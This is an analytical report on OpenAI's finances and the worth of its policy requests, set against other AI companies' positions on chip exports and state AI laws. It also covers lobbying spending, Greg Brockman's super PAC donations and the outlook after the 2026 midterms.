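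### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to RTTNews. It therefore spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its research costs included more than $10 billion for services from Microsoft.

Revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and $6.7 billion in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. In the third quarter it rose by about half to $10 billion, but the company still had large operating losses, according to Sky News Arabia's *شركة OpenAI تواصل تكبد خسائر كبيرة رغم ارتفاع إيراداتها*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

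These figures don't separate American from foreign revenue. But OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, over twice the population of the United States, so most must live abroad. Their share of revenue is probably smaller than their share of users, because people in poorer countries are less likely to pay. Still, a company with this many foreign users has an interest in the world building on "democratic rails".

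The company's largest need is compute. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and in February 2026 it gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. Even the lower figure averages $120 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in the year, so it was in no immediate danger. But index.vn relays a report that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told colleagues the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

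OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and is designing its own with Broadcom, but it still depends heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and is a guarantor of one of its data centres. Scarcer chips or more expensive financing would threaten OpenAI's plans.

Chinese models threaten OpenAI's prices, and The Decoder mentions a price war with both Anthropic and Chinese developers. But OpenAI missed revenue targets in early 2026 partly because it lost customers to Anthropic, according to index.vn. Weakening Chinese competitors would help OpenAI, but it would still face Anthropic, which was taking much of its business.

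### What its requests are worth

Only some of OpenAI's requests can be priced, and most of the figures below are rough illustrations.

| Request | Possible value to OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Tax credit for AI data centres | Up to $140 billion over three years, shared with its Stargate partners |
| Guarantees on loans for American-made chips | $1 billion a year for each percentage point off the interest on $100 billion |
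| Fair use for training data | Perhaps billions of dollars a year in licences, plus possible damages for past copying |
| Faster federal purchasing | $360 million a year from a million users at $30 a month |
| Preemption of state laws on frontier models | No sound estimate |
| No country caps on chips | No sound estimate |
| Strict chip controls on China | No sound estimate |

The price of existing licences is the best guide to what OpenAI stands to gain on copyright. Its agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth about $250 million over five years. A hundred agreements of that size would cost $5 billion a year, an eighth of OpenAI's current annualised revenue. The real number could be much higher or lower, since courts might allow most training and few publishers are as large as News Corp.

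Federal sales are worth little to OpenAI relative to the attention it gives them. A million federal users would add only about 1 per cent to its revenue. But government customers can lead to others, and OpenAI already dominates AI sales to Congress. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports, from House records, that ChatGPT gets nearly 90 per cent of congressional offices' visible AI spending, and that Democrats spend the most. The people who will regulate OpenAI are also its customers, although the sums are small.

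Fines are too small to explain why OpenAI wanted state law preempted. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and OpenAI now takes in that much every 13 minutes. A delayed release or a large liability claim would cost the company far more, but nobody knows how often state laws would cause either.

Removing country caps would let foreign partners pay for more of OpenAI's data centres. Strict controls on China would also help OpenAI by weakening competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. Supporting such controls in March 2025 therefore had almost no downside for OpenAI. It had a significant downside only later, when it meant opposing Trump and Nvidia.

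### When the strategy would cost OpenAI money

OpenAI gave up some business in July 2024, when it began blocking developers in mainland China from its models. The loss was limited because Chinese law would have made it very hard to offer ChatGPT there anyway.

OpenAI did not go as far as Anthropic, which refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere. An executive there told the *Financial Times* that the policy would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's sales to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore suggest that it was unwilling to give up a similar amount. It also went quiet on chip controls when they became politically awkward, and it announced no human rights conditions for its data centre in the Emirates.

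OpenAI has been more willing to accept disadvantages for the sake of safety. It paused its most capable models in September 2026, and it has supported outside audits that it would have to undergo itself. These actions are some evidence that it means what it says about the dangers of AI, but not that its claims about China are right, because a company can sincerely fear its own models and still use competition with China as a convenient argument.

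### How other companies argue

The positions of six companies can be set beside what each of them sells or buys:

| Company | Main interest | Diffusion rule, early 2025 | Chips for China | State AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sells models, buys chips, wants data centres abroad | Keep the tiers, drop the caps | For controls, then silent, then for limits | Preempt them in 2025, endorse some in 2026 |
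| Anthropic | Sells models, buys chips, has a reputation for safety | Keep it and tighten it | For stricter controls | Keep them unless Congress passes a rigorous law |
| Google | Sells cloud computing, models and its own chips | Reduce the burden on American cloud companies | Its trade group opposes the bills | Preempt those on frontier models |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing power worldwide, owns part of OpenAI | Drop the caps, keep the security rules | For giving American buyers priority | For a national standard |
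| Meta | Sells advertising, builds models, buys chips | Less exposed, as it rented out no computing power | Less vocal | Against a patchwork, with its own political spending |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Scrap it | For sales | For federal rules instead |

Each company's position on the diffusion rule closely follows its interest. Nvidia, which would have lost sales, called the rule "misguided" within hours of its release. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Trump to remove the rule's caps. Microsoft was building data centres in several of the capped countries. Google warned in its March submission against "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security.

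Anthropic wanted to reduce the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could get without a licence. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting large data centres. This was the strictest position of the six, but it did little harm to Anthropic's business, since the company sold no chips and had no data-centre programme for foreign governments. OpenAI was about to launch such a programme when it asked for the caps to be removed.

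Chip sellers and buyers conflict just as clearly over China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Nvidia's lost sales in China at an estimated $50 billion, so its arguments for selling there deserve considerable skepticism. In late 2025 Microsoft and Anthropic backed a bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft's support also served its own interests, because it is one of those American customers.

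The trade group dispute of September 2026 is more informative. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked the armed services committees in a letter to remove the three chip bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three and left the group, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). ITI replied that its members were "aligned" in believing the bills would undermine the American tech stack.

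OpenAI was publicly silent on the bills that autumn, but it belonged to a trade group that publicly opposed them, three months after OpenAI's own blueprint had called for stronger export controls. Members don't agree with everything a trade group does, and many stay for its work on other subjects. But OpenAI could have publicly disagreed or resigned, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic gave up a fair amount by leaving the group, which suggests that its position is sincere. It opposed Nvidia, a supplier that had agreed to invest in it, and lost the group's help on other issues. But Anthropic would also benefit from chip controls, because they would slow the Chinese companies that it accuses of copying its models. The backing of Heritage Action and American Compass, two conservative groups that Curi lists among the supporters, may be better evidence in favor of the bills. Neither group sells AI or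 chips, and conservatives who usually distrust regulation had no obvious reason to side with Anthropic.

### State laws and Anthropic's own interests

In March 2025 Google and OpenAI both asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, also wanted strong preemption. That December, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. State safety laws don't regulate Nvidia, but the company sells more chips when its customers build faster.

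Advocacy groups often treat these companies as a bloc. Tech Oversight, for example, names OpenAI with Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies pushing for preemption. That description of OpenAI is now incomplete, because the company still wants a national standard but has endorsed state laws in the meantime.

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but Anthropic already publishes safety policies and tests its models, so it would have to change less than a company that does neither. Customers who care about safety may also prefer a company that asks for regulation.

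In October, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). So Anthropic's disagreement with OpenAI doesn't make it a neutral judge. The disagreement is useful mainly because it shows that a company with similar products and a similar need for chips could take a different position and still do well.

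### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. It spent about $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024, according to the Brennan Center, and $2.99 million in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.02 million, nearly double the $560,000 it spent in the same quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives figures for the second quarter.

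| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $3.0m | $1.0m | $1.2m |
| Anthropic | Under $3.5m | $1.6m | $2.0m |
| Nvidia | $5.0m | $1.3m | $1.3m |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | $2.6m | $3.0m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6m | $4.1m | $5.3m |
| Meta | $26.3m | $7.1m | $6.0m |

OpenAI spends less on lobbying than Meta, Google and Microsoft, though their totals exaggerate the difference because they also lobby on much besides AI. Anthropic, whose main lobbying subjects include export controls, has also outspent OpenAI in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work across all industries in 2025.

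Spending rose again in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22 per cent more than in the second quarter. POGO's totals run higher than Issue One's, so the two can't be added together. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

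Even these larger sums are tiny compared with what OpenAI and its partners could gain. If the wider tax credit were worth $140 billion to them, raising the chance of getting it by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $14 million, about twice what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying from November 2023 to June 2026.

Federal lobbying reports cover contacts with federal officials and the work behind them, but not lobbying in state capitals, and usually not blueprints, op-eds or events. Much of Lehane's work is of the kinds left out. In September 2026 OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company had already influenced California's and New York's AI transparency laws. These are among the laws OpenAI now wants Congress to use as a model, so it is recommending rules it helped shape.

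### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

Much larger sums come from individuals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In 2025 they gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, and pledged the same amount for 2026. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The couple's $50 million in donations to the two groups is about 17 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

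Leading the Future's other backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes AI super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Stan says OpenAI backs these groups, which the company disputes.

OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and has no employee-funded political action committee. It says that the Brockmans support Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It adds that no outside political group speaks for the company, and promises to be open about any change.

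The distinction is legally real, and it also came to involve policy. By September, OpenAI was endorsing California bills on AI safety while money from its president, Brockman, supported Leading the Future, a group that wanted to block state rules. But Brockman helps run OpenAI, and much of his wealth depends on its success. A state legislator who sees the group attack a colleague is unlikely to care whether the money came from OpenAI or from Brockman. OpenAI can therefore benefit from the group's threats without paying for them or agreeing with them.

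OpenAI's statement also does not mention nonprofits that spend on elections without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and such nonprofits before the midterms, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman and Brockman among the donors. The estimate combines companies with individuals, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's statement was false.

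In February 2026 Anthropic openly gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The gift weakens the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money" is against regulation. Most of it may be, but Anthropic gave nearly seven times what OpenAI spent on registered lobbying in 2025.

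### After the November elections

OpenAI had prepared for either party to win the midterms. In January 2026 Lehane offered candidates of both parties proposals that included free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains and age checks to protect children. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, found the proposals notably different from Trump's AI Action Plan, although both warned about China. By October the industry was bracing for a Democratic Congress, according to Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*.

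OpenAI's September hires fit the same approach. One is a Republican who worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives. Another, Jessica Schumer, worked in the Obama White House and is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats when OpenAI hired her. The Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

The AI industry spent money on the November elections but did not get the Congress it wanted. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well. OpenAI will probably ask the new Congress for what it supported in 2026: mandatory federal testing, a national standard based on the state laws it helped to shape, and limits on China's access to chips. Democrats will probably find these easier to support than what Lehane proposed in March 2025, but they may still disagree with OpenAI about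 preemption and whether the government should be able to block a release.
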